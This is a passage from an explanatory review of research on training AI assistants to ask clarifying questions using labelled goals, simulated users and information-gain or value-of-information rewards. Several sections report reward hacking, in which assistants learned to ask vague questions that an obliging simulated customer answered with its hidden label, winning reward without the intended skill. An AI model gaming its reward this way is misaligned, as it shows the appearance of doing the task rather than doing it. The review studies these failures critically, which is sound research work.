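# Whether AI assistants trained on labelled user goals learn to ask about what people really want

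## Labelled goals, stated requests and real intent

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks that people describe in ordinary language. Most now run on large language models (LLMs), which produce text one fragment at a time. Assistants write code, edit documents and change orders in online shops. The requests they receive are often underspecified, meaning that they leave out information the assistant needs to do what the user wants. The assistant can then guess, look up the missing information or ask a clarifying question.

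Several research groups train assistants to ask users what they want. They mostly use tasks where the user's goal is already written down, because this lets them run practice conversations without people and mark the results automatically. An assistant trained this way might learn to find out what people want, or it might learn only the narrower skill of recovering a written goal that was hidden from it. The two skills can look the same on a test built from such written goals.

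A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a way of marking them. In one such task, a customer might write to an online shop, "exchange my keyboard", and the task file might read "quiet switches, black". That entry is the goal label, the written record of what the user in the task is supposed to want. Now suppose the message came from a real woman who wants her typing to stop waking her child at night. A keyboard with quiet switches might solve the problem, but a soft silicone one might work better, and she may not know that silicone keyboards exist.

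Suppose a user wants to exchange her keyboard because its noise wakes her child, but at first she says only that she wants an exchange. Her labelled goal specifies quiet switches and a colour, and doesn't mention the child. Her stated requirement is what she has said she wants, in the request or in an answer. Her real intent is what she is trying to achieve, whether or not she has said it or could say it. If the assistant asks about switches and she answers "quiet ones", her stated requirement moves closer to both the label and her real intent. If it asks about colour, her answer moves her stated requirement closer only to the label, because colour doesn't affect the noise. If it asks what is wrong with her current keyboard, she may mention the child.

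### Why requests arrive incomplete, and why assistants guess

People normally leave things out when they speak. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) point out that speakers can do this because listeners fill in what the context makes obvious, but an LLM that serves a wide public often lacks that context. In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) sort the gaps by source: a word with two meanings, a goal not yet defined ("Help me write a report"), a missing place or date, or a user's mistaken belief that the assistant already knows something. The last source they list, user replies that are vague, wrong, contradictory or off the subject, appears only during the exchange.

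*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones. It calls a request ambiguous if it has several valid readings, any of which could plausibly satisfy the user, and underspecified if it lacks information without which the task will probably fail. The two can overlap, because the missing information may be which reading the user had in mind.

A wrong guess about what a user wants can have serious consequences. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It advises assistants to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask when appropriate.

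One plausible reason assistants guess anyway is how companies train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare candidate replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The raters normally see the conversation so far and rank possible next replies. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this favours answers that are complete but presumptuous. For example, a rater might compare two replies to "exchange my keyboard". One reads "Done, a black one is on its way", and the other asks what the customer would like instead. The first looks finished, and the rater cannot see that the customer will send the black keyboard back, or that the question would have led to the right keyboard two messages later.

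*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point formally. It defines R\*(t | g) as how well a whole conversation t serves the user's goal g, with a penalty for the user's time. RLHF usually rewards each reply on its own, and a high total reward across replies does not guarantee a high R\*.

Both groups propose to judge a reply by what happens after it. Zhang and colleagues let the user answer the clarifying question, then check whether the model's next reply contains the answer that this user expected. If asking and answering directly score the same, they prefer the direct answer, so that the model does not learn to ask needlessly. Wu and colleagues simulate the conversation some turns ahead and average R\* over the possible continuations. Both methods require someone to answer the model's question during training and a known goal for judging the outcome. People could supply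 both, but Wu and colleagues consider it too costly to collect several continuations from people during training. A program therefore answers instead, based on a written goal.

The raters who prefer a direct answer have some reason to. Pu and colleagues stress that a question interrupts the work, adds delay and makes a busy person switch attention. Asking about everything would be a nuisance, so an assistant has to learn when a question is worth the interruption.

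### The parts of the training loop

An asking policy is the rule an assistant learns for deciding whether to ask a question and which one to ask. In the ideal version described by Luo and colleagues, each request has slots (destination, budget, date), some of which the assistant must fill before it can answer. At any point a slot is unfilled, filled or in conflict. The assistant keeps asking until every required slot is filled and no slot is in conflict, and then it answers. An assistant under-clarifies if it answers too early and over-clarifies if it asks when it already has enough information.

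It is hard to decide which slots are required. Luo and colleagues record only whether the assistant should ask or answer at each turn. They do not list the required slots for each request, because doing so by hand would be expensive and ambiguous. Their benchmark still depends on somebody's judgement about what matters, but records it only as a choice between asking and answering.

An assistant can fill some empty slots without asking the user. Tao, Tao and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents*, mark each missing item as one to ask the user about, retrieve with a tool, or work out from known facts. The keyboard's current model is probably in the order database, so the assistant should look there. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of clarification in software engineering, adds that a good question must concern information that affects the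 result and that the user can realistically provide.

A simulated user is a program, usually a language model given the goal label, that answers in place of a person. The reward is the number that the policy is trained to increase. Zhang and colleagues use a short factual answer as the goal label, while Wu and colleagues use a finished document or a problem with a known solution. *When and What to Ask* (2026) uses a list of checkpoints, each naming a piece of missing information.

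Much of the work on shop and airline assistants uses τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses it partly because it combines an LLM that plays the customer, an agent that can use tools, and an automatic reward. Each task includes an instruction describing the customer's goal and constraints. The keyboard label is a very short instruction of this kind.

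### Four places where the label can enter

A study can use the goal label to write the opening request, guide the simulated user's answers, set the reward and calculate the final score, though it may use the label for only some of these.

Pu and colleagues make opening requests by taking complete task descriptions and deleting, blurring or generalising important details. They discard any resulting request that is a different but valid task. This makes sense for a benchmark, because otherwise nobody could tell which result was right. But people often send requests like the discarded ones. Someone with a broken keyboard, for example, might say "Exchange my keyboard" and have no preference about switches.

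Researchers can also have the simulated user write the opening message from the label. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) do this on τ-bench in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, telling the simulated user either to reveal information gradually or to put everything in the first message. How underspecified the request is therefore depends on which instruction the experimenter picks, and the label contains whatever the request leaves out.

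The label enters training most obviously through the simulated user's answers. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, a 2026 paper on training LLMs to clarify, gives its simulated user "oracle access to the latent user intent", which here means access to the label. The program has only that text and whatever it can improvise from it, though a reader can easily take the phrase to mean that it knows what a person would want. Deng and colleagues tell their simulated customer not to invent facts, and to say it does not remember when the agent asks for details that the instruction lacks. Under that rule, the keyboard customer would answer a question about colour promptly and accurately, but would say she doesn't remember why she wants a quiet keyboard, which is the most useful question in the exchange.

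The label determines which questions receive a high reward. Deng and colleagues use an information-gain reward, which is larger the more an answer raises the model's probability of the label. Before computing it, they use a language model to rewrite the label in the first person and remove data formatting and remarks about the customer's personality, such as "shy", while keeping addresses and order numbers. Their derivation also assumes that the user's intent is fixed before the assistant asks anything. That holds for a label stored in a text file but may not hold for a person, who might make up her mind while answering.

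τ-bench bases its final score on outcomes. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a task passes if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome on file and the agent's messages contain the information the task calls for, which a program checks by matching strings of text. The success rate is the share of tasks that pass. An assistant that orders the black keyboard with quiet switches passes, while one that learns about the child and sends the silicone keyboard fails, even if the customer would have been pleased with it.

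When the same text serves all four purposes, nothing in the loop can independently reveal an error in that text. The simulated user confirms the label, training rewards the assistant for recovering it, and the score measures whether the assistant acted on it. Benchmark tasks do contain mistakes. τ-bench's maintainers released corrected task sets in March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. Another risk is goal leakage, in which the assistant receives goal information or credit that a real user's answers would not have supplied. Zhang and colleagues guard against one form of it by rejecting any simulated reply that contains the target answer outright.

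Labels are still useful because, in a shop, they are often close to the real intent. Somebody who received the wrong size usually just wants the right size. The keyboard case is awkward because the customer has a reason for her preference that would change what she ought to get.

### Four meanings of "it generalises"

A claim that a trained asking policy generalises could answer any of these questions:

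1. Does it work on new tasks of the same kind? After practising on keyboards, the assistant meets a customer who wants to exchange a lamp, in the same shop and with the same tools.
2. Does it work in new domains? The customer wants to change a flight, and the missing details are dates, fares and bags.
3. Does it work with other answerers? Another program, or a person, replies in place of the simulated user from training.
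4. Does it reach intent outside the label? The assistant finds out about the child, although no label it practised on contained a reason of that sort.

To test an assistant on new tasks of the same kind, researchers use held-out tasks, which they reserve for testing. Deng and colleagues train on retail conversations, then test on held-out retail tasks and on airline tasks, so they test both new tasks and a new domain. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* instead trains afresh on one of its datasets and describes the result as portability of the recipe. This shows that the training method works on a second dataset, but not whether the assistant trained on the first could have handled the second set of questions.

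A policy could pass every held-out shop task by always asking about colour, size and payment, because shop labels consist of such details. Those questions would help little with a passenger who needs to know whether her fare allows a change. A policy can therefore succeed on new tasks by learning the format of the labels, without learning much about when information is missing.

Moving from the shop to the airline changes the tools and the rules, but the same simulated user may still be answering, with the same patience and access to the label. An assistant can become good at asking questions that suit this simulated user. For example, if the label included the force needed to press a key, the simulated user could give the figure at once, but most customers wouldn't know it. Like the simulated personas that Luo and colleagues built, people may also answer vaguely ("quietish, I suppose"),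 remark on delivery times, or refuse to answer and demand that the assistant get on with it. Deng and colleagues themselves caution that real users may give noisy, incomplete or ambiguous feedback over several turns.

A study can use real participants and still not test intent outside the label. Suppose researchers give each participant a card reading "quiet switches, black", let them chat with the assistant, and compare the order with the card. This would be a useful test of how the policy copes with human phrasing, impatience and forgetfulness. But the participants want quiet switches only because the card says so, and have no underlying reason, such as a child asleep next door, for the assistant to discover. Training on labels also gives the policy little incentive to ask about a customer's motives. Such questions take a turn and may bring no reward, so training could well make them rarer.

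Success further down the list doesn't guarantee success higher up, either. An assistant might be very good at drawing out a shopper's reasons but hopeless with airline fares. Intent outside the label is the hardest of the four to test with the usual methods, because they score the result against the label. A proper test would involve asking the customer, some weeks after the keyboard arrived, whether the child now sleeps through the night.

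## What a reward based on a known goal can teach

Training an assistant requires a score soon after each practice conversation, for a great many conversations, but real outcomes, such as whether a child now sleeps through the night, can take weeks to learn. A goal label makes the scores easy to produce. Researchers have found several ways to turn a label into a score, and a question that scores well under one method may get no credit under another.

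### Scoring a question by the answer it leads to

In their 2024 method, Zhang and colleagues judge a question by the reply that follows it. They started from queries that people had typed into Google. For many of these, annotators had recorded several correct answers, often because they understood the query differently. Zhang and colleagues treat each answer as what a separate user who typed the same words expects.

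During training, the model proposes several replies to a query, some direct answers and some clarifying questions. A question's score is the share of simulated users who respond to it and then get exactly the answer they expected. A direct answer is scored the same way, except that every user receives the same answer. Training then favours replies with higher scores.

Suppose four customers all write "exchange my keyboard", but each wants a different combination of switches (quiet or clicky) and colour (black or white). Sending a quiet black keyboard satisfies one of the four and scores 0.25. Asking about the switches and then guessing the colour satisfies two and scores 0.5, so the question becomes the preferred reply.

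Three base models trained with this method scored 4 to 5% higher on F1 than the same models trained on ordinary preferences. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that at least one user expected with the share of expected answers that the model gave. A version trained to choose between asking and answering made that choice about 3% more accurately than existing methods did. Because the method considers several users for each request, a question scores well only if it helps distinguish between them. But each recorded answer counts as one user, so an interpretation that one searcher in a hundred has in mind carries as much weight as the obvious one.

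### Rewarding the finished task

A simpler approach is to let the conversation run to its end and reward the assistant only if the task passes. Asking a question then raises the assistant's expected reward only if it makes the right result more likely, which is arguably what everyone wants from a question.

But a single score at the end gives little information about which step helped. In a common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all the attempts get the same score, for example because they all fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using two small models and groups of five attempts. Early in training, all five attempts had the same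 outcome in 31 to 42% of groups on two benchmarks. On τ²-bench, a relative of τ-bench in which the simulated customer can also use tools, the figure was 76% for one model and 81% for the other.

An assistant might ask about the switches, learn that the customer wants quiet ones, and then enter the wrong order number. Kong and colleagues call this an "honorable failure", but if the reward is for the finished task, the assistant scores the same as one that failed without asking anything. An assistant can also succeed by luck. With four equally likely goals, one that never asks will still send the right keyboard a quarter of the time, and training will reinforce not asking.

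In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) report their results as task success, but their reward is the sum of a format score and a quality score and doesn't include task success. The format score checks that the model has put its reasoning and its question between the right markers. For the quality score, a language model rates the question for relevance, clarity, specificity and the like. They used task success earlier, when choosing the training data, and kept only synthetic conversations in which asking had led to a completed task.

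Their 7-billion-parameter model went from completing 25.6% of tasks to 46.2%, and its conversations became shorter, although the reward doesn't penalise unnecessary questions. They also trained a version on pairs of conversations, one in which the assistant asked and succeeded and one in which it didn't ask and failed. That version reached 45.7%, with a reported spread of about 3 points, so the elaborate scoring of questions added little to what the model could learn from comparing success with failure. I would not put much weight on the size of either gain, since the training and test data came from the same part of the same dataset.

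The same language model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the practice conversations, rated the questions and played the user in the tests. An assistant could therefore do well by learning which questions that one model rates highly.

### Rewarding information about the goal

An information-gain reward gives each question its own score, so a good question earns credit even if the assistant later botches the order. The idea comes from the mathematics of experiments. Before asking, the assistant is uncertain about the goal. A good question is one whose answer will, on average, remove a lot of that uncertainty:

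I(G; A | Q, x) = H(G | x) − E[H(G | x, Q, A)]

Here x is the conversation so far, Q is the question, A is the answer and G is the user's goal, which the assistant doesn't know. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With n equally likely goals, H is log₂ n bits, so one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely goals. E is the average over the answers the user might give. The left-hand side, I, is the expected information gain.

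In the example of the four keyboards, all are again equally likely, so the uncertainty at the start is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The assistant asks which switches the customer wants. Whatever she answers, two keyboards remain, and the uncertainty is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The question therefore reduces the uncertainty by 2 − 1 = 1 bit. A question about colour also leaves two keyboards, so it gives the same reduction.

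Deng and colleagues point out that nobody can compute this average for open-ended conversation, because it runs over every goal a person might have and every reply they might give. In training, though, the goal label is on file. They therefore score only the answer that the simulated user actually gave, against the one goal on file:

R = (1/L) [log P(G\* | x, Q, A) − log P(G\* | x)]

- G\* is the goal label, written out as text.
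- L is the number of tokens in the label, tokens being the fragments in which a language model reads and writes.
- P(G\* | x) is the probability the model gives to the label's wording when it has seen only the conversation so far.
- P(G\* | x, Q, A) is the same probability once the model has also seen the question and the answer.

A program obtains these probabilities by feeding the label to the model one token at a time and recording the probability the model assigned to each token. If the model asks no questions, the two probabilities are equal and the reward is zero. In the keyboard case, the answer "quiet" raises the probability of "quiet switches, black" from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of 1 bit, which the formula divides by L.

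By Bayes' theorem, the reward before division by L equals the logarithm of P(A | G\*, Q, x) / P(A | Q, x). This ratio compares how likely the answer is from a customer with this label with how likely it is from customers in general. "Yes, please" gets a reward close to zero because almost any customer could say it.

Deng and colleagues give a worked example in which a customer wants to exchange size 6 black synthetic trainers for size 10 grey leather ones and pay with a particular gift card. One candidate question is whether she still wants the grey pair. She says yes, the label's average log-probability falls from −3.26 to −3.32, and the reward is −0.05. Another candidate question is how she would like to pay. She names the gift card, the average rises to −2.62, and the reward is 0.65.

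The payment question does look better, but some of its reward may have come from the size, colour and material of the customer's old shoes, which the simulated customer repeats in her reply although nobody had asked about them, and which appear in the label. The gift card number also has seven digits. If every seven-digit number were equally likely, learning it would provide about 23 bits, compared with 1 bit for the choice of switches. Dividing by L doesn't change this comparison, since both questions share a label. The reward is therefore higher for details that are hard to guess, whether or not they matter much to the customer. Deng and colleagues reduce this problem by instructing the model not to ask for anything it can look up with its tools.

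### When the answer changes nothing

Suppose the shop has only black keyboards in stock, and the customer would rather have either colour than keep her old keyboard. Asking about colour still gains 1 bit of information and earns as much reward as asking about switches, even though the assistant will send a black keyboard whatever she says.

Value of information accounts for this. It is the expected result of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best action available now. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when assistants on long tasks should ask, traces the theory to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. The value also depends on timing, since a question about switches is worth nothing once the parcel has left.

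If the right keyboard counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the keyboard questions come out as follows.

| Question | Information gain | Value with both colours in stock | Value with only black in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which switches? | 1 bit | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Which colour? | 1 bit | 0.25 | 0 |
| Which switches and which colour? | 2 bits | 0.75 | 0.5 |

With only black in stock, a guess about switches is right half the time and an informed choice is always right, so asking about them is worth 0.5. The value of a question also depends on what the assistant can do. If the customer would rather have a refund than a black keyboard, and the assistant can give refunds, asking about colour becomes useful again.

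*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, an assistant that makes this calculation during the conversation, with no training. A language model lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. For each candidate question, REVOIR simulates the answers, updates the weights, and estimates how good its best reply would then be. It subtracts a penalty for the user's reading and writing, and asks only if the result is higher than its estimate for acting at once.

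They show that if the assistant chooses the best action from a fixed set, and there is no penalty for asking questions, an answer can't lower the expected result, but raises it only if different answers would lead to different actions. They also show that expected information gain is the special case of their method in which the payoff is the logarithm of the assistant's belief in the true intent, asking carries no penalty, and acting reveals nothing. Training on information gain therefore, in effect, rewards an assistant for understanding what the user wants, whether or not the user gets a better result.

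To test whether the difference matters in practice, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran a version of REVOIR that had information gain as its objective but was otherwise unchanged. On ambiguous factual questions with a small Llama model, REVOIR's best setting scored 0.553 for correctness with 5.6 questions per conversation, while the information-gain version peaked at 0.540 with 5.3. That gap is small. The more convincing result is that the information-gain version, when given a larger budget, asked as many as 9 questions without scoring any higher.

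When a user can correct a bad answer afterwards, acting also gives the assistant information, which again changes whether it should ask first. In that setting, REVOIR needed 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation, while the information-gain version needed 6.9 for a marginally better score (0.58 against 0.57). On simulated household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. Language models played the users throughout, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that testing with real users is an important next step.

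REVOIR looks only one question ahead, an acknowledged limitation, and the table shows how that can go wrong. If each question carries a penalty of 0.3 and both colours are in stock, neither question alone gains enough to offset its penalty, so an assistant that looks only one question ahead will guess. Asking both in turn would gain 0.75, more than the total penalty of 0.6.

Other work in 2026 applies the same theory. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, weigh the benefit of an answer against the mental effort of giving it. They object to assistants that ask whenever their confidence drops below a fixed threshold, because a level of confidence that is fine for a casual game may be reckless in a medical diagnosis. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark of decisions that can be written as optimisation problems. A solver, a program that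 finds the best decision exactly, calculates how much each missing fact could change that decision, so no annotator or language model has to judge whether a question was worth asking. The benchmark can include only decisions with a precise mathematical form, which excludes a wish for a quieter household.

In principle, a reward for the finished task already teaches an assistant the value of information. The value of a question is the difference in success between asking and not asking it, averaged over enough attempts, at least as the benchmark's check measures success. A reward for information gain measures that value somewhat less accurately but provides a score at every turn.

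### From the label to a person

The argument that training on labels will help real people needs three premises:

1. The label is right. It records what the user wants, including whatever would affect what they ought to get.
2. The possible goals in training resemble those of real users, both in kind and in how common they are.
3. The simulated answers resemble the answers that real users would give.

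If all three hold, a question that raised success in training should, on average, raise it for people too. (With an information-gain reward the argument also needs the information to bear on the decision, for the reasons above.)

Some labelling errors do little harm to the asking policy. Suppose a task file lists "black" when its author meant "white". The assistant asks about colour, the simulated customer answers "black", and the question earns the same 1 bit as it would with the correct file. The assistant still learns that colour is worth asking about. Scattered errors like this do more damage to the final score than to the asking policy.

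Omissions do more harm if every label shares them. If no label gives a reason for the exchange, the question "What is wrong with the one you have?" earns up to 1 bit when the customer says "It's too noisy", because that answer points to quiet switches. It earns nothing more when she mentions the child. More practice on the same kind of label can't correct this.

The second premise can fail simply because a preference is more or less common in training than in real use. If half the customers in training want quiet switches but 95% of those in the real shop do, asking about switches yields 0.29 bits of information in the shop instead of 1. With only black keyboards in stock, the value of the question falls from 0.5 to 0.05, because the assistant could send a quiet keyboard without asking and be right 95% of the time. A policy trained on those tasks may still ask everyone. The benchmarks make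 this failure likely, since their designers remove details from requests so that there will be something to ask about.

A customer can also have a kind of goal that none of the four labels covers. If she would be happiest with a silicone keyboard, no training conversation shows the assistant what to ask her. Calculating the value of information has the same problem. If the assistant never considers silicone, no answer about the child could change its choice, so the calculated value of asking about the child is zero. REVOIR has some advantage here, because a general language model proposes the possible intents and might suggest a light sleeper without a label to prompt it.

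The third premise failed in Deng and colleagues' early experiments. Their simulated customer was cooperative and answered vague questions, such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", with the next piece of the label. The assistant soon learned to ask such questions repeatedly, which earned high rewards but failed in more complex cases that needed precise questions.

Their remedy was to train the assistant with a stricter simulated customer, which answers vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked." This stopped the assistant from getting the labelled goal just by asking a vague question. But it also assumes that real people reveal nothing when asked such questions, which may be just as wrong. A real customer who hears "Is there anything else I should know?" may well mention the child, but the strict simulated customer teaches the assistant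 not to ask.

### Rewarding a change in the next action

Kong and colleagues score questions without consulting the label. Their method, InfoPO, looks at what the assistant does after it hears an answer and estimates how much the answer influenced that action:

r = (1/K) [log π(a | h, o) − log π(a | h, ∅)]

Here h is the conversation before the answer, o is the answer, and a is the action the assistant took next, either a message or a tool call. K is the number of tokens in that action, and π is the probability the assistant gives to it. The symbol ∅ stands for the placeholder "No information found.", which a program puts in place of the answer. A question earns a high reward if its real answer makes the action much more likely than the placeholder does.

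This is closer to value of information than Deng and colleagues' reward is. If only black keyboards are in stock and the assistant's next step is to order one, asking about colour gets very little reward because the answer hardly changes the probability of that step. But the match is loose, because a question also gets credit if the answer changes the assistant's next message without changing what the customer gets, as when the assistant replies "Sorry, we have no white ones". The formula also has no term for whether the new action is better, so a customer who says "clicky" by mistake can shift the next action as much as one who knows what she wants.

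Kong and colleagues prove that some information of this kind is necessary. If there are M equally likely intents and the assistant must identify the right one with an error rate of at most δ, the rewards over a conversation must add up, on average, to at least log M − h(δ) − δ log(M − 1), where h(δ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability δ. For the four keyboards and no errors, that is 2 bits. But the proof defines success as identifying the intent. A shop with only black keyboards can satisfy its customers with 1 bit, so the theorem doesn't establish which questions a real task needs.

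InfoPO therefore adds a reward for completing the task. The information score has the most weight when all five attempts in a group end the same way, and the reward for success gains weight as the outcomes diverge. The label still guides the simulated user and usually defines success, so only the score for each question is calculated without it.

Most of InfoPO's improvement depends on the reward for success. Averaged over Kong and colleagues' benchmarks, one small model scored 0.326 before training and 0.481 after full InfoPO training. Trained with the information score alone, it scored 0.319, slightly lower than before training. A second model improved from 0.267 to 0.312 with the information score alone and to 0.455 with the full method.

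Kong and colleagues then tested whether their method, like Deng and colleagues', could reward vague questions. They defined a targeted question as one that asks for at least one item on a predefined list, such as an order number or an email address, and a generic question as a broad opener like "Could you tell me more?" They counted each type among the tenth of turns with the highest information scores, both for the full method and for a version with a fixed weight on information.

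| | Full InfoPO | Fixed weight on information |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top tenth | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the top tenth | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average score of a targeted question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average score of a generic question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Under the full method, targeted questions earned more than generic ones, even when Kong and colleagues compared only turns with responses of similar length. With the fixed weight, generic questions earned slightly more, and conversations grew longer. A reward for influencing the next action can therefore be abused in the same way as a reward for revealing the label. The changing balance between this reward and task success limited the abuse.

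The test is reassuring about one bad habit, but it relies on the benchmark's definition of a good question. A question counts as targeted only if it asks for something on a list of details such as order numbers and email addresses. "What is wrong with the keyboard you have?" would count only if someone had included the customer's reason on that list.

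## Tests on new tasks with simulated users

Deng and colleagues trained an assistant on shop conversations and then tested it on airline tasks, to see whether asking targeted questions was useful outside the shop. A list of order numbers and email addresses can help to show whether an assistant asks such questions in the shop where it trained, but not whether they are useful elsewhere.

The researchers left the agent, the model that does the work, unchanged and added a much smaller model, the questioner, only to decide whether to ask the customer something. Each time the agent uses a tool, for example to look up an order, the questioner reads the conversation and either stays silent or asks one question. They trained it from Qwen3-1.7B, an Alibaba model with 1.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

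Its training data came from 2,676 decision points in 500 conversations on τ-bench's retail training tasks. At each point, the questioner produced eight candidate responses, a simulated customer answered any questions among them, and the information-gain reward scored the results against the goal label. Training then favoured the higher-scoring candidates.

### From the shop to the airline

The tests used 115 held-out retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Deng and colleagues don't say whether customers, orders or products from the retail training tasks recur in the held-out ones, so a held-out task might be a new request from a customer who appeared in training. In the airline tasks, the passenger is still a language model with a hidden instruction, and the questioner can still act only after a tool call.

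The language model that tidied the labels for the reward made a mistake in the only full example that Deng and colleagues print. In the raw label, a customer wants to exchange an office chair without armrests, and the details of the replacement are blank. In the tidied label, she wants to exchange the chair "to none", and the detail about armrests is missing. Errors like this can misdirect the reward, but they don't affect the test scores, which depend on the final database.

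With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the success rates came out as follows.

| | Retail (115 tasks) | Airline (50 tasks) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questioner | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained questioner | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Questioner trained on a language model's ratings | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Questioner trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |
| Customer gives every detail at the start | 20% | 16% | 0 |

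On retail, the trained questioner raised the agent's successes from 19 to 21. On airline, the gain was 3 points, or an average of one and a half tasks per run over three runs. At a success rate near 15%, a single run of 50 tasks has a standard error of √(0.15 × 0.85 / 50), or about 5 points. This is the typical gap between the rate in a sample and the rate over endless similar tasks. Repeating the run reduces chance variation within each task, but not the variation that comes from which 50 tasks were picked. Comparing two conditions on the same tasks also removes some noise, but Deng and colleagues report neither the spread between runs nor a task-by-task count, so we can't tell how much. Based on this agent alone, the gain could easily be due to chance.

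Results from other agents strengthen the evidence. Deng and colleagues attached the same questioner, with no further training, to four more agents: Qwen3-32B, GLM-4-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Success rose for all five agents on both retail and airline tasks. Ten gains out of ten are hard to attribute to chance, although the agents all faced the same tasks, so these aren't five separate experiments.

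The published average gain is 3.7 points, but the figures for the individual agents average 3.4. Both averages give the 50 airline tasks as much weight as the 115 retail ones. With every task weighted equally, the questioner added about 21.5 successes across 825 agent-task pairs, or 2.6 points. Eight of those successes were in retail, and six came from DeepSeek-V3.2 on airline tasks. That agent's airline success rate rose from 30% to 42%, but it reached 40% with an untrained Qwen3-8B questioner.

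The effect is probably real and fairly small. Across the five agents, the questioner asked 1.2 questions per task and lengthened the whole exchange by only 0.3 steps.

The questioner trained on a language model's ratings of question quality matched the information-gain version on held-out shop tasks. On airline tasks, it did worse than having no questioner at all, so the two methods would have looked equal if tested only on shop tasks.

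### How much missing information was costing

The last row of the table is the full-information baseline, in which the simulated customer states her whole goal in the first message. The Qwen3-8B agent still fails at least 80% of the tasks. With full information, it completes four more retail tasks and less than one more airline task. Missing information therefore explains very few of this agent's failures, so even perfect questions would have helped little.

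The trained questioner nevertheless beat the baseline on the airline tasks, 17.3% to 16%. Deng and colleagues suggest that a long opening message overloads the agent, which does better when the constraints arrive one at a time. That could well be true, but the difference is only two thirds of a task per run.

Their experiment with forced questions gives the idea more support. They made the questioner ask up to a set number of questions per conversation. Average success rose from about 15% to over 21%, above the 18% that the agent averaged with full information, so that baseline is not an upper limit here. Success kept rising as the limit went from 6 questions to 16 and then levelled off, though a real customer would not answer 16 questions to exchange a keyboard.

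Repetition by the simulated users could also produce this pattern. The customer in the example of the trainers restated her whole request when the agent asked only about payment, and replies like that may remind the agent of details it had lost track of. A person who answered only "with the gift card" would not provide that reminder.

Some questions also come too late. One simulated passenger wanted a cabin upgrade for "up to $600", which could have meant the upgrade alone or the whole fare. The questioner asked which he meant only after the agent had upgraded him. The agent then checked the cost against the budget and the result looked correct, but the agent had broken the airline's rule about confirming a change before making it. Because the questioner asks only after a tool call, it cannot prevent a mistake the agent makes in that call.

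### The obliging customer

Repetition is a mild version of the problem that spoiled the early training runs, in which the simulated customer answered vague questions with pieces of its label. With the four equally likely keyboards, a precise question about switches earns 1 bit. If the assistant asks "Anything else?" and the simulated customer recites its label, "Quiet switches, and black, please," the question earns 2 bits, so the reward favours the vague question. A person might answer "No, that's all," which supplies no information. The assistant has learned how one program responds to a cue, and the high reward doesn't reveal this.

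For training, Deng and colleagues therefore switched to their stricter customer. They also had to tell it what to do if the questioner sent the placeholder text from its own instructions in place of a question. (It replies, "Who are you talking to?")

The tests used the obliging simulated customer again, so a vague question could still get a useful answer, and a precise one could get more information than it asked for. The customer's obligingness can't fully explain the trained questioner's gain, because the untrained questioner spoke to the same customer, asked three times as many questions and gained nothing. But some of the gain may depend on it. Running the same tests with the strict customer would have helped to show how much.

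Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their reward needs the user's true goal, which is available only in controlled environments. A shop that deployed the questioner couldn't keep training it this way on real customers, because it would have no labels for their goals. In the lay summary for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Deng and colleagues write that targeted clarification makes agents more reliable and efficient "in real-world settings", but their experiments included no real customers.

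### What other tests changed

Four other projects have tried a trained asking policy on something new.

- *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* introduces CIGAsk, a model that answers questions about financial reports. A typical query asks for an amount without saying which year.
- *When and What to Ask* trains on maths problems and medical exam questions from which a language model has removed details.
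- Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) train CLARITI, a questioner for incomplete software bug reports.
- Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, train an assistant to complete requests for pictures.

What each test can establish depends on what changed after training and what stayed the same.

| | New at test time | Same as in training |
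|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Airline tasks and tools, four more agents, a more obliging customer | A goal on file, which the customer can read |
| *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* | Trivia and web-search questions | Short questions with an answer on file |
| *When and What to Ask* | Science and reasoning questions, instructions from another benchmark | The model that plays the user and marks the answers |
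| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Other software projects, a different model to write the incomplete reports | The complete report decides what a user can answer |
| Pranav M R and colleagues | People in place of simulated users | Pictures, with a target chosen in advance |

### Bug reports and exam questions

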